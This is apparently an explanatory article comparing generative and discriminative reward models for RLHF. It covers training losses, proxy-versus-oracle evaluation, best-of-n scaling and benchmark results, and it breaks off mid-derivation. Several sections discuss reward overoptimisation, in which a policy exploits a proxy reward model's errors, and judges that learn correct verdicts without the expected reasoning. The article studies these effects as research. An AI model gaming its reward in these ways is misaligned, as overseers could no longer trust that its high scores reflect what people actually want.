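# Generative and discriminative reward models for RLHF: where each generalises and how to compare them fairly

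## The two kinds of reward model, and what proxy and oracle scores measure

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model towards answers that people prefer. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict which one they will pick. The language model, called the policy during this training, is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

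Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model, called its backbone, and there are two common ways to get a score from it. A discriminative reward model has an added layer that outputs a number. A generative reward model outputs its judgement as tokens, the words and word-pieces that language models read and write. It might output "A" to prefer the first of two answers, or "Yes", or a mark out of ten. Even when both kinds start from the same backbone and learn from the same comparisons, they often behave differently, especially on answers unlike those in the training data.

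### From preference pairs to a trained policy

An early and still typical example is the summariser that Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues built at OpenAI for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They first fine-tuned a language model on human-written summaries of Reddit posts. For each post they sampled summaries from several sources, including the current policy, and paid labellers to pick the better of two. Their public dataset holds 64,832 such comparisons. They then added a randomly initialised linear layer to a copy of the fine-tuned model and trained the resulting reward model to predict the labellers' picks. Finally, they used the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimisation) to adjust the policy to raise the reward model's score.

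The score is only part of what PPO maximises. For a post x and a summary y the full reward is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where r is the reward model's score, π the policy's probability of writing y, and π₀ the same probability under the fine-tuned model from which the policy started. Averaged over the policy's own outputs, the log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The coefficient β sets the price of moving. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for charging it. It deters the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps the policy's summaries close to those on which the reward model trained. The second reason amounts to an admission that nobody should rely on the scores far from the training data.

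Best-of-n sampling uses a reward model without changing the policy. The policy generates n answers to the same prompt, and the reward model selects the one with the highest score. Researchers often compare reward models this way because it takes less compute than a reinforcement-learning run.

### The two losses

In a discriminative reward model the added layer, or scalar head, turns the backbone's internal representation of a prompt and an answer into one number, r(x, y). Training usually minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, which takes its name from a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons:

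−log σ(r(x, y_a) − r(x, y_b))

Here y_a is the answer that the labeller preferred, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the model scores the preferred answer 1.2 and the other 0.4, the difference is 0.8. σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model gives the labeller's choice a 69 per cent chance, and the loss is about 0.37. If the scores were swapped, that chance would be 31 per cent and the loss 1.17.

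The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 give a loss of 0.37, as does any other pair with the same difference, so training doesn't fix the absolute level of the scores, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*. Stiennon and colleagues therefore shifted their scores so that the reference summaries averaged zero. Without some such step, you can't tell which answer is better by comparing a 3 from one reward model with a 5 from another.

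A generative reward model can learn from the same labelled pair. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, put an instruction, the user's input and both answers into one string and train the backbone to continue it with "A" if the first answer is better and "B" if the second is. When the first is better, the loss is

−log π(A | prompt, x, y_a, y_b)

which is the ordinary next-token loss of a language model, applied to a single token. Say the backbone gives "A" a logit of 2.0 and "B" a logit of 0.5, logits being the raw values that the model converts into probabilities. If all other tokens have negligible probability, "A" gets σ(2.0 − 0.5), about 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20.

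The calculations look the same because the two losses have the same form. Wang and colleagues derive this for a version with label smoothing, in which the training target leaves a small probability ε on the wrong label. Their loss is −log σ(Z_A − Z_B) + ε(Z_A − Z_B), where Z_A and Z_B are the logits for the right and wrong labels. When ε is zero, only the Bradley-Terry term remains. At ε = 0.1, the value they used, the loss is lowest when the model gives the right label a probability of 90 per cent, which is a logit gap of about 2.2, and it rises if the gap widens further.

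The two kinds of model differ less in their objective than in how they compute its inputs. Each Bradley-Terry score depends on the prompt and one answer, whereas the logits for "A" and "B" each depend on the instruction, both answers, and the order of the answers. The generative model also computes its logits with the output layer learned in pretraining, while a scalar head typically starts from random weights.

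A judge's label compares two answers, so it has to be converted into a reward for one answer, and there is more than one way to do this. Wang and colleagues have a language model write a reference answer and ask their judge to compare the candidate with it. Because such judges tend to favour one position, they run the comparison in both orders and average the two probabilities that the candidate wins. Probabilities of 0.82 and 0.70 would give a reward of 0.76. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) instead inverts the Bradley-Terry formula and takes log(p/(1 − p)), which turns the same 0.76 into about 1.15. The choice matters once the judge is nearly certain, because going from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.01 to the first reward and about 0.7 to the second.

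### Readout, number of answers and reasoning

In the example, the scalar-head model took in one answer at a time, the label-token judge took in two, and neither wrote out any reasoning. How many answers a model takes in and whether it writes out reasoning are separate design choices, although papers often use "generative" to cover both.

A judge that replies in tokens can evaluate a single answer. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, describe a variant that asks the backbone whether an answer is good and uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward. Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, notes that a pairwise comparison can also produce a single number, a score for relative preference. A judge need not reason before it gives a label. Mahan and colleagues train two judges from the same 8-billion-parameter backbone, an answer-only judge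 that outputs its label immediately and a reasoning judge that writes an argument first. Wu also lists "semi-scalar" models, which have one head for a number and another for a written critique.

| Design | Reward read from | Answers per input | Written reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model of Stiennon and colleagues | scalar head | one | no |
| "Yes" judge in Razin and colleagues | token probability | one | no |
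| Label-token judge of Wang and colleagues | token probability | two | no |
| Reasoning judge of Mahan and colleagues | token after reasoning | two | yes |

Surveys define generative reward models differently. Liu and colleagues require explicit critiques, a definition that hardly covers a judge that gives only a verdict. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts token probabilities as well as critiques. If an experiment compares a reasoning judge that sees two answers with a scalar head that sees one, the models differ in output type, use of reasoning and number of answers seen, and a win for the judge could come from any of these. Reasoning can make a large difference. When Mahan and colleagues prompted their untrained backbone to act as a judge, its accuracy on a set of general preference pairs was 52.25 per cent with an immediate label and 67.75 per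 cent with reasoning. Reasoning was not the only source of that gain, because they also took a majority vote over 32 samples.

The word "pairwise" can be confusing because it can describe either a reward model's loss or its input. The Bradley-Terry loss is pairwise because it needs two answers, but the model takes only one answer at a time. During training, the backbone scores each answer independently of the other, and the loss uses the difference between the scores. After training, the model is a function that assigns a number to any single answer, as Wang and colleagues say. A model with pairwise input, like their label-token judge, needs a second answer every time it is used.

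Scoring answers individually always gives a consistent order, whereas a pairwise judge can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Mahan and colleagues count the lack of a single underlying score as an advantage, because it lets the judge represent a wider range of preferences. But the comparisons then have to be turned into a ranking. Wang and colleagues either score every answer against one reference or go through the list keeping the best answer so far, which takes n − 1 comparisons for n answers. Models can also take a whole set of answers at once, using training losses designed for sets.

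### Two other meanings of "generative"

In statistics, "generative" and "discriminative" have an older, different meaning. A generative classifier models how the inputs arise, such as what spam and ordinary mail each tend to look like, and uses that to infer the label. A discriminative classifier models only the probability of the label given the input. By these definitions, both kinds of reward model are discriminative. The label-token loss has a term for the label but none for the probability of the prompt or the answers. A judge that also generates reasoning is still discriminative, because it models the reasoning and the label given the prompt and the answers.

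Before training their model on preferences, Wang and colleagues train it to write pairs of answers to a prompt, using the loss −log π([y_a, y_b] | x) and no preference labels. This stage models how answers arise, which is closer to the older sense of "generative". The stage is their addition, and generative reward models don't require it.

There is a third type of reward model for which people sometimes use the same word. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs without building a separate reward model, and a reward can then be read off the trained policy:

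r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The reference model π_ref is normally the model that training started from. If an answer has a log-probability of −40 under the trained model and −43 under the reference, and β is 0.1, its reward is 0.1 × (−40 + 43) = 0.3. A model used this way is called an implicit reward model. It scores one answer at a time and, as Razin and colleagues explain, can be trained on the same data and with the same Bradley-Terry loss as a scalar-head model.

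An implicit reward depends on the probability of writing the answer, while a generative reward model's reward depends on the probability of writing a verdict about the answer. The two are easy to confuse because both come from a language model's token probabilities. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, describe the DPO reward as reward modelling merged into a generative model and propose a "discriminative policy" as the remedy. "Generative" here refers to the model behind the DPO reward, not to judges that write "A" or "B". *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) treats discriminative, generative and implicit rewards as separate categories, and Wu files DPO under approaches with no dedicated reward model. The separation is worth keeping because implicit models generalise differently, which Razin and colleagues attribute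 to their reliance on the exact tokens of an answer.

### Proxy, oracle and overoptimisation

Any of these models only approximates what people want, and a policy trained against it for long enough will exploit its errors. Stiennon and colleagues showed this by optimising policies to varying degrees against an early version of their reward model, then asking labellers to compare the results with the reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Further optimisation made them worse, although the reward model predicted that they were getting better, and by the end its scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

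Measuring this properly with people is expensive, since every point on the curve needs fresh judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a model, and later experiments have borrowed heavily from their design. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the ground truth. They called it the "gold" reward model; others call it the oracle. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs and held back the rest for validation. Each smaller model was a proxy, an approximation to the oracle learned from a limited number of its judgements. They then optimised a policy against the proxy alone, by PPO or best-of-n, and used the oracle to score the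 resulting answers.

The proxy and oracle scores both rose at first, but later the proxy score kept rising while the oracle score fell. This is overoptimisation, and it is visible only because the outputs were also scored by an oracle that the policy was not optimised against. Larger proxies and more preference data led to higher oracle scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size learned almost nothing.

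Plotting such curves requires a measure of how much optimisation has taken place. For best-of-n Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence between the selected answers and the policy's ordinary ones, computed from n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With natural logarithms, the formula gives 0 for n = 1, as it should, since picking from one answer changes nothing. It gives 3.99 − 0.98, or about 3.0, for n = 54, and 5.50 − 1.00, or about 4.5, for n = 244. The divergence grows slowly, increasing by about 1.5 when the number of samples more than quadruples.

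We can derive the formula by replacing each answer's score with its rank among all possible answers, written as a fraction u between 0 and 1. For an ordinary sample, every u is equally likely. For the best of n samples, u has density n·u^(n−1), which is highest near u = 1. The KL divergence is the average of the log of that density, log n + (n − 1) log u. For the best of n, log u averages −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

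The argument assumes that no two answers share a rank. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the formula is in general only an upper bound on the divergence, though many papers had treated it as exact. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The true divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69, for any n, whereas the formula gives 4.5 at n = 244 and keeps growing with n. For paragraph-length answers the error is usually small. The paper bounds it by 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely answer, and any single long answer is very improbable. Ties are a more realistic concern with generative judges. A judge that scores out of ten will give many of 244 answers the same score, and picking at random among them is weaker selection than the formula implies.

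Gao and colleagues found that simple curves fit the oracle score. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they have

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy, and this β is not the KL penalty coefficient in the PPO reward. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2, which is a KL of 4 or about 148 samples, and the gain falls to zero by d = 4. The researchers chose the best-of-n form from data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. They also warn against using KL to compare methods. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL of 4.5 does not represent the same amount of optimisation in both.

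### Why the oracle score falls

Gao and colleagues think the oracle score falls mainly because optimised answers drift outside the range on which the proxy was trained. For example, a proxy trained only on cases where longer answers were better may keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping. Noise in the proxy does not explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score equals the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise of the same variance. Selecting an answer that the proxy puts 2 points above average then yields, on average, a true gain of 1 point. The other point is noise, but more selection still brings more true reward. Gao and colleagues inferred the effect of drift from the shape of the curves and did not isolate it. If they are right, overoptimisation is largely a failure of generalisation, and how a reward model is built could well affect when it sets in.

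Their experiments don't show which construction is better, because every proxy had a scalar head. The same limit applies to the most thorough recent successor, *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), which used a 70-billion-parameter oracle and scalar-head proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As the number of comparisons M rose from 600 to 300,000, the highest oracle score that best-of-n could reach grew roughly with √(log M), which increases by only about 40 per cent over that range. For the smallest proxy, log M fits nearly as well, so the exact form is less certain than the diminishing returns. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that overoptimization also occurs in DPO-style training, which has no separate reward model, and that the reinforcement-learning curve fits there too,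 with GPT-4's preferences as the oracle.

An oracle's scores are correct by definition. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out any gap between the labels and what people intend, and that reward models' errors may be correlated. Their oracle and proxies were all scalar-head models from the GPT-3 family. If a similar oracle were used to compare scalar-head models with generative judges, it might make some of the same errors as the scalar-head models.

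"Proxy" also has a second meaning. Gao and colleagues use it for the reward model being optimised. In the best-of-n experiments of Wang and colleagues, the reward models under test choose the answers, and the proxy is a separate model that only scores the chosen answers. It is trained on 40,000 comparisons from the same collection as the reward models' training data. An oracle trained on preferences from a different collection scores the same answers. A high proxy score means that the answers suit the preferences in the first collection, and a high oracle score means that they suit those in the second. Because the answers aren't optimised against this proxy, a gap between its score and the oracle's is evidence about transfer from one set of preferences to another. To detect overoptimisation in these experiments, one has to check whether the oracle score starts to fall as n grows.

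## Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar preferences after training on the same data

The simplest test of transfer from one set of preferences to another does not involve a policy. Researchers train both kinds of reward model on the same labelled pairs, then count how often each model picks the preferred answer, first on held-out pairs from the same source and then on pairs from elsewhere. Random guessing would be right half the time. For the unfamiliar pairs, most papers use *RewardBench* (2024), a collection of about 3,000 prompts covering chat, safety and reasoning, each with one preferred and one rejected answer. It includes prompts chosen to fall outside the usual training distribution.

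### Training a judge on its own reasoning

Mahan and colleagues ran an early comparison of this kind. Their models, all built from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, included a Bradley-Terry model with a scalar head, an answer-only judge and several reasoning judges. They used two training datasets. UltraFeedback has about 61,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, with preference labels from a language model, and UltraInteract has multi-step solutions to mathematics, code and logic problems.

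A reasoning judge is difficult to train because preference datasets contain verdicts but no reasoning. Mahan and colleagues adapted STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), a method in which the model generates its own reasoning. The judge writes an argument and a verdict for each pair of responses. The researchers keep only the arguments whose verdicts match the labels, fine-tune the judge on them, and repeat the process on the next third of the data.

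Training this way on UltraFeedback did not improve the judge's accuracy on held-out pairs, which was 67.4 per cent afterwards. One likely reason is that there are only two possible verdicts, so a worthless argument passes the filter about half the time.

A second version also learned from the failures. Write j⁺ for an argument and verdict that matched the label, and j⁻ for an argument and verdict that did not. The researchers then applied the DPO loss to the two:

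−log σ(β log [π(j⁺) / π₀(j⁺)] − β log [π(j⁻) / π₀(j⁻)])

Here π is the judge being trained, π₀ is the reference model, and all probabilities are conditional on the prompt and both answers. Minimising this loss makes successful arguments more probable relative to unsuccessful ones. This version worked much better, and "the reasoning judge" refers to it in the results below.

After training on UltraFeedback, the Bradley-Terry model, the answer-only judge and the reasoning judge all scored between 73 and 74 per cent on held-out pairs. On RewardBench, the reasoning judge scored 81.9 per cent, the answer-only judge scored 78.9 per cent, and the Bradley-Terry model scored lower than both. The reasoning judge's lead came mainly from the safety prompts, where it scored 91.0 per cent and no model without reasoning scored above 81.8 per cent. On chat and reasoning prompts, the answer-only judge did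 about as well as the reasoning judge.

Training on UltraInteract separated the models far more. On held-out pairs, the Bradley-Terry model reached about 94 per cent and the reasoning judge 90.2. On the reasoning prompts in RewardBench, the Bradley-Terry model fell below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so something it had learned from UltraInteract must have steered it towards the worse responses on the new problems. On the same prompts, the answer-only judge scored 70.8 per cent, an untrained judge that reasoned first scored 76.6, and the trained reasoning judge scored 87.2. On the other RewardBench prompts, training slightly lowered the reasoning judge's accuracy, from 78.0 per cent to 75.0.

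These figures don't show an advantage for generative models in general. The answer-only judge is also generative, yet on RewardBench's reasoning prompts it scored lower than its backbone did without any preference training. The comparison puts the answer-only judge at some disadvantage, since the untrained backbone wrote out arguments and took a vote over 32 of them. When the backbone had to give its label immediately, it scored only 60.6 per cent on RewardBench as a whole, so training on UltraInteract may still have improved answer-only judging.

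### What voting added, and why the source of the reasoning matters

Mahan and colleagues' headline scores for generative models come from majority votes over 32 samples. Voting can help a reasoning judge because each sample may contain a different argument. It offers an answer-only judge very little, since repeated sampling only estimates label probabilities that the model has already computed. Their results after the third round of training show the effect of voting on two kinds of reasoning judge:

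| Source of reasoning | Training data | Held-out pairs, 1 sample | Held-out pairs, 32 votes | RewardBench, 1 sample | RewardBench, 32 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's own attempts, DPO | UltraFeedback | 72.1 | 73.6 | 79.2 | 82.6 |
| Judge's own attempts, DPO | UltraInteract | 85.6 | 90.2 | 74.4 | 79.2 |
| Explanations of a known label | UltraFeedback | 71.2 | 73.2 | 67.6 | 69.5 |
| Explanations of a known label | UltraInteract | 90.4 | 90.8 | 58.2 | 58.2 |

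With a single sample, the reasoning judge trained on UltraFeedback scores 79.2 per cent on RewardBench, almost the same as the answer-only judge's 78.9. (The 81.9 in the paper's main text matches the second round of training.) Reasoning therefore gave no clear advantage on RewardBench without voting over 32 sampled arguments. The UltraInteract result is more robust, because the reasoning judge led the answer-only judge by 16 points on reasoning prompts, while voting added about 5 points on RewardBench as a whole.

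The lower half of the table describes judges trained on after-the-fact rationales. The researchers gave a model the correct label, asked it to explain why that answer was better, and trained the judge on the explanations. These judges matched the DPO judges on their own training distribution but did badly on RewardBench, so writing an argument before the verdict is evidently not enough to make a judge generalise. Over three rounds of training on UltraInteract, their accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 85.1 to 90.8 per cent, while their accuracy on RewardBench fell from 68.6 to 58.2 per cent.

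Mahan and colleagues suggest that the explanations differ from what the judge would write unaided, so on new problems it produces reasoning unlike any it trained on. The evidence from their other experiments is mixed. A judge trained entirely on GPT-4's reasoning reached only 70.5 per cent on RewardBench, and another improved from 69.6 to 78.3 after switching from GPT-4's reasoning to its own. But a judge that started with reasoning from the larger Llama-3.1-70B fell from 77.1 to 63.4 after the same switch. Another possible cause is the learning rate, which for the judges trained on after-the-fact explanations was 20 times that of the other models and could have damaged abilities the backbone already had.

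*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also finds that a reasoning judge can learn to give correct verdicts without the expected evidence. It trains judges to list the differences between two answers, turn the important ones into criteria, and then decide. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct verdicts raised an 8-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 84.2 to 85.4 per cent on RewardBench. It lowered accuracy from 73.5 to 71.8 per cent on RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can detect small differences in substance despite distracting differences in style. The share of correct verdicts that lacked the expected evidence rose from 11.5 to 21.6 per cent. When the reward also required the listed differences to match reference evidence, accuracy was 86.1 per cent on RewardBench and 76.1 per cent on RM-Bench, and the share of correct verdicts lacking that evidence fell to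 5.1 per cent.

In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) better isolate the effect of reasoning. They trained a single model, based on Qwen3-8B, to work in two modes. By default it gives "A" or "B" as its first token (the fast mode), but an extra token at the end of the prompt makes it reason first. The weights, the training pairs and the number of answers in the input are therefore identical in both modes. Reasoning raised accuracy from 87.5 to 91.9 per cent on RewardBench, from 80.3 to 88.2 on RM-Bench, and from 65.1 to 72.4 on JudgeBench, a set of difficult tasks with objectively correct answers. The initial training on immediate labels also helped the reasoning mode, which reached only 87.6, 83.4 and 70.7 per cent on the three tests without it. The later training in reasoning left the fast mode's accuracy almost unchanged. The paper describes the fast mode as "scalar-style",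 but the model has no scalar head, so these figures don't show how scalar heads generalise.

### A scalar head against an answer-only judge

In the GRAM experiments, Wang and colleagues excluded reasoning from the comparison by using answer-only judges. They trained these judges and scalar-head models on the same 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a general preference collection, for one epoch with the same learning rate and batch size. They used two backbones, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The familiar test was 1,000 other pairs from Unified-Feedback. The unfamiliar tests were RewardBench and HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty.

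| Backbone | Reward model | Unified-Feedback | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Discriminative | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
| 8B | Discriminative, with added text loss | 72.7 | 77.4 | 79.7 |
| 8B | Generative, answer-only | 66.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| 3B | Discriminative | 68.3 | 72.8 | 76.1 |
| 3B | Discriminative, with added text loss | 65.6 | 71.2 | 72.4 |
| 3B | Generative, answer-only | 65.3 | 78.8 | 77.2 |

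At both sizes, the plain discriminative model scores 2.5 to 3 points higher than the generative model on familiar pairs and about 6 points lower on RewardBench. The generative model leads in all four RewardBench categories, by between 1.3 points (chat, 3B) and 10 points (reasoning, 3B), so its overall lead there doesn't come from a single type of prompt.

The lead on unfamiliar pairs is better supported than the deficit on familiar ones. With 1,000 test pairs, an accuracy near 68 per cent has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a deficit of 2.5 or 3 points could be partly due to chance. On RewardBench the standard error is about 1 point, so a 6-point difference is hard to attribute to chance. Neither standard error accounts for variation between training runs.

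The models in the "added text loss" rows keep the scalar head but combine the Bradley-Terry loss with the ordinary loss for generating text. At 8 billion parameters, this removed more than half of the deficit on RewardBench and nearly all of it on HHH-Alignment, and it gave the best score of any model on familiar pairs. At 3 billion parameters, it made all three scores worse. Some of the generalisation gap at the larger size therefore comes from how people usually train scalar heads, but adding the text loss may not help with a different backbone.

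Wang and colleagues' complete GRAM method scored higher still on RewardBench, with 85.1 per cent at 8B and 83.6 per cent at 3B. It adds label smoothing and an extra stage in which the model learns to write pairs of answers. The discriminative models had no equivalent stage, so the rows for the plain models give a fairer comparison of the two formats. Those models still differ in how many answers they read at once as well as in output format, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

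Members of the same group later repeated the comparison with other data. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds of model from the 3B backbone on HelpSteer3, a collection of 40,500 labelled pairs, and found that the generative model did clearly better on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. This time, however, the generative model had more information to learn from, because both models were trained on the same choices by human annotators but only the generative model was also trained on the annotators' written explanations.

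### More data, and cleaner data

Scalar-head models have nevertheless often topped reward-model leaderboards. The best example is *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a family of Bradley-Terry models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Liu, Zeng and colleagues collected 40 million preference pairs and trained the models on 26 million of them with the standard loss. The version built on Llama-3.1-8B scored 96.4 per cent on RewardBench and 92.8 per cent on RM-Bench. The best generative judges in their comparison, which had 32 to 70 billion parameters, scored 93.9 and 83.9 per cent.

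RewardBench was close to saturation by then, but the result also held on its harder successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which uses new human-written prompts. Models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original. Most of its 1,865 cases set one good answer against three worse ones (*Beyond Rubrics*, 2026), so guessing gets a quarter of those right. Skywork's Llama-based 8B model scored 84.1 per cent, ahead of a 72-billion-parameter generative judge that uses written criteria (82.1), and of Gemini 2.5 Flash (77.2) and Claude Opus 4 (76.5), both used as judges. These were strong competitors in mid-2025, though much more capable models exist now.

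Even in 2025, the scalar-head model did not score highest on every benchmark. On JudgeBench it scored 80.0 per cent overall, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 86.2 per cent at its highest effort setting. The scalar-head model did better on knowledge questions (76.6 to 67.5) but worse on coding (78.6 to 100) and reasoning (75.5 to 89.8), as one would expect if judging coding and reasoning answers depends on working through the problem.

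Better data can affect accuracy much more than the choice between a scalar head and a label token. An earlier Skywork scalar-head model on the same Llama backbone scored 93.1 per cent on RewardBench but only 64.7 per cent on RM-Bench. The new model scored 28 points higher on RM-Bench, whereas the gap between formats in the GRAM experiments was 6 points. On RM-Bench's hardest comparisons, accuracy rose from 49.3 per cent, roughly chance, to 86.5 per cent.

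More data alone did not produce the improvement. In an ablation on an earlier version of the dataset, Liu and colleagues found that adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the model they started from. With curation, about 290,000 pairs were enough for an 8B model to beat the previous best open reward model, a 70B model, on the average of six benchmarks.

Annotators first checked pairs under detailed guidelines, using search engines for factual claims and running code to see whether it worked. The researchers then trained a reward model, looked for pairs that it got wrong, and retrieved similar pairs from the unverified pool. A group of language models labelled the retrieved pairs, with related human-labelled examples in the prompt. After eight rounds of this, the researchers used reward models to check the existing labels on the remaining millions of pairs, and used language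 models where a reward model's preference differed from the label.

Human labels improved the starting model by 3.2 points when annotators had the full guidelines and tools, compared with 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two answers. Filtering by language models without human examples added just 0.1 points. But language models acting as judges supplied many of the final labels, so part of the accuracy of one of the strongest discriminative reward models comes from generative judgement. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence that scalar heads are inherently better.

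### How far equal data settles the question

Several of these models share the Qwen3-8B backbone, which makes it possible to look at very different amounts of data without also changing the size or family of the model:

| Model built on Qwen3-8B | Type | Preference pairs used | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, fast mode | answer-only | 20,000 | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 |
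| Wu and colleagues, slow mode | reasoning | 20,000 | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 |
| Chen and colleagues | reasoning | 55,000 | 86.1 | 76.1 | not reported |
| Liu and colleagues | scalar head | 26 million | 93.7 | 82.6 | 73.4 |

Trained on 1,300 times as many preference pairs, the scalar-head model beats Wu and colleagues' reasoning judge by 1.8 points on RewardBench and 1.0 on JudgeBench, but loses by 5.6 on RM-Bench. This suggests that reasoning can make up for a lot of missing preference data, though the judge has to generate an argument for every comparison. The table isn't enough to estimate how much data reasoning can replace, because the two models' pairs came from different sources and their training methods differed.

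Chen and colleagues report that their judge surpasses all open-source reward models, but this does not hold against Skywork-Reward-V2, which their comparison leaves out. The Skywork model on the same backbone scores 7.6 points higher on RewardBench and 6.5 higher on RM-Bench. Even the 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork model scores higher, with 90.3 on RewardBench and 78.7 on RM-Bench. The scalar-head models that Chen and colleagues did include were existing models, each trained on its own data, so their table is not evidence about which format is better.

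A fair comparison also has to control for the backbone. Liu and colleagues trained two discriminative models on the same 26 million pairs, and the one based on Llama-3.1-8B scored 92.8 on RM-Bench while the one based on Qwen3-8B scored 82.6. If a generative judge used one of these backbones and a scalar head used the other, the choice of backbone could determine which appeared more accurate.

The GRAM table therefore remains valuable even though stronger discriminative models exist. Its plain models had the same backbone and labels, so the 6-point gap must come from how the two models read answers and learn from them. For someone with a few hundred thousand ordinary preference pairs and no budget for written reasoning, the table is good evidence for an answer-only judge. The UltraInteract experiment, however, is a reason not to rely on that judge when the training data are narrow.

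Reward models trained on the same data can still differ in training settings and test-time computation. A learning rate that suits a label token may not suit a scalar head, and the added text loss shows how much one change to the training recipe can affect the result. Mahan and colleagues' best reasoning judge used the same labelled pairs as the other models but wrote 32 arguments per comparison at test time. A developer with a fixed budget might prefer to use that computation for a larger scalar-head model.

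A comparison at one amount of data also cannot show what happens at another. The discriminative model's deficit might shrink with more varied training pairs, because fewer test prompts would be unfamiliar. Skywork's pairs came from more than 40 public sources, and it is doubtful whether RewardBench is still out of distribution for a model trained on them. A generative judge might improve just as much with the same data. Wang and colleagues report that GRAM reached 91.6 per cent on RewardBench with more fine-tuning data. None of these studies trained both kinds of model on Skywork's 26 million pairs, which would test this directly.

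Small differences near the top of RewardBench may also be misleading. Liu and colleagues found that gains from about 80 per cent to above 90 did not reliably carry over to seven newer benchmarks, and *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after RLHF. The plain models in the GRAM comparison score between 72 and 80 per cent, below the range where Liu and colleagues found this problem.

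## Discriminative models ahead on the proxy and behind on the oracle

A fixed test set measures how a reward model ranks answers that somebody else selected. In best-of-n sampling, the reward model selects the answer itself, and every extra candidate is another chance to pick one that it overrates. Wang and colleagues also tested their GRAM reward models with best-of-n sampling. The discriminative models picked answers that scored well on a proxy but lower on an oracle than the generative models' picks.

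### The best-of-n experiment

The prompts came from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 everyday instructions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated up to 244 answers to each prompt, at a temperature of 0.75 so that they would differ. One of the reward models under test, the picker, chose one answer from each set, and the separate proxy and oracle models scored it.

| Role | Model | Training data |
|---|---|---|
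| Writer | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | no further training |
| Picker | discriminative, generative or GRAM; 3B or 8B backbone | 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback |
| Proxy | discriminative, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct backbone | 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback |
| Oracle | discriminative, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct backbone | preferences from AlpacaFarm |

A generative picker needs a reference answer, so Wang and colleagues drew one candidate at random for this role and had the picker score every other candidate against it in both orders. The reference itself got a score of 0.5. Scoring 244 candidates this way takes 486 passes through the model, each over two answers, while a scalar head needs 244 passes, each over one answer. If the random reference is poor, it can also make the good candidates hard to tell apart, because most candidates beat it with a probability near 1 and tiny differences decide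 which of the good ones wins.

Going from 1 to 244 candidates raises the KL divergence from 0 to 4.5. Over this range, the discriminative models scored well on the proxy but less well on the oracle, while GRAM scored well on both. The baselines' oracle scores fell beyond a KL of about 3, or some 54 candidates. Wang and colleagues attribute this fall to overoptimisation and describe it as common to the baselines, which include the plain generative model. The generative format seems to have raised that model's oracle score without preventing the decline. Wang and colleagues published curves but no table of values, so we can rank the models but can't say exactly how far apart they are.

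### What GRAM adds to a plain generative model

GRAM differs from the plain generative model mainly in its first training stage, in which it learns to write pairs of answers. The log-probability of a pair splits into two terms:

log π([y_a, y_b] | x) = log π(y_a | x) + log π(y_b | x, y_a)

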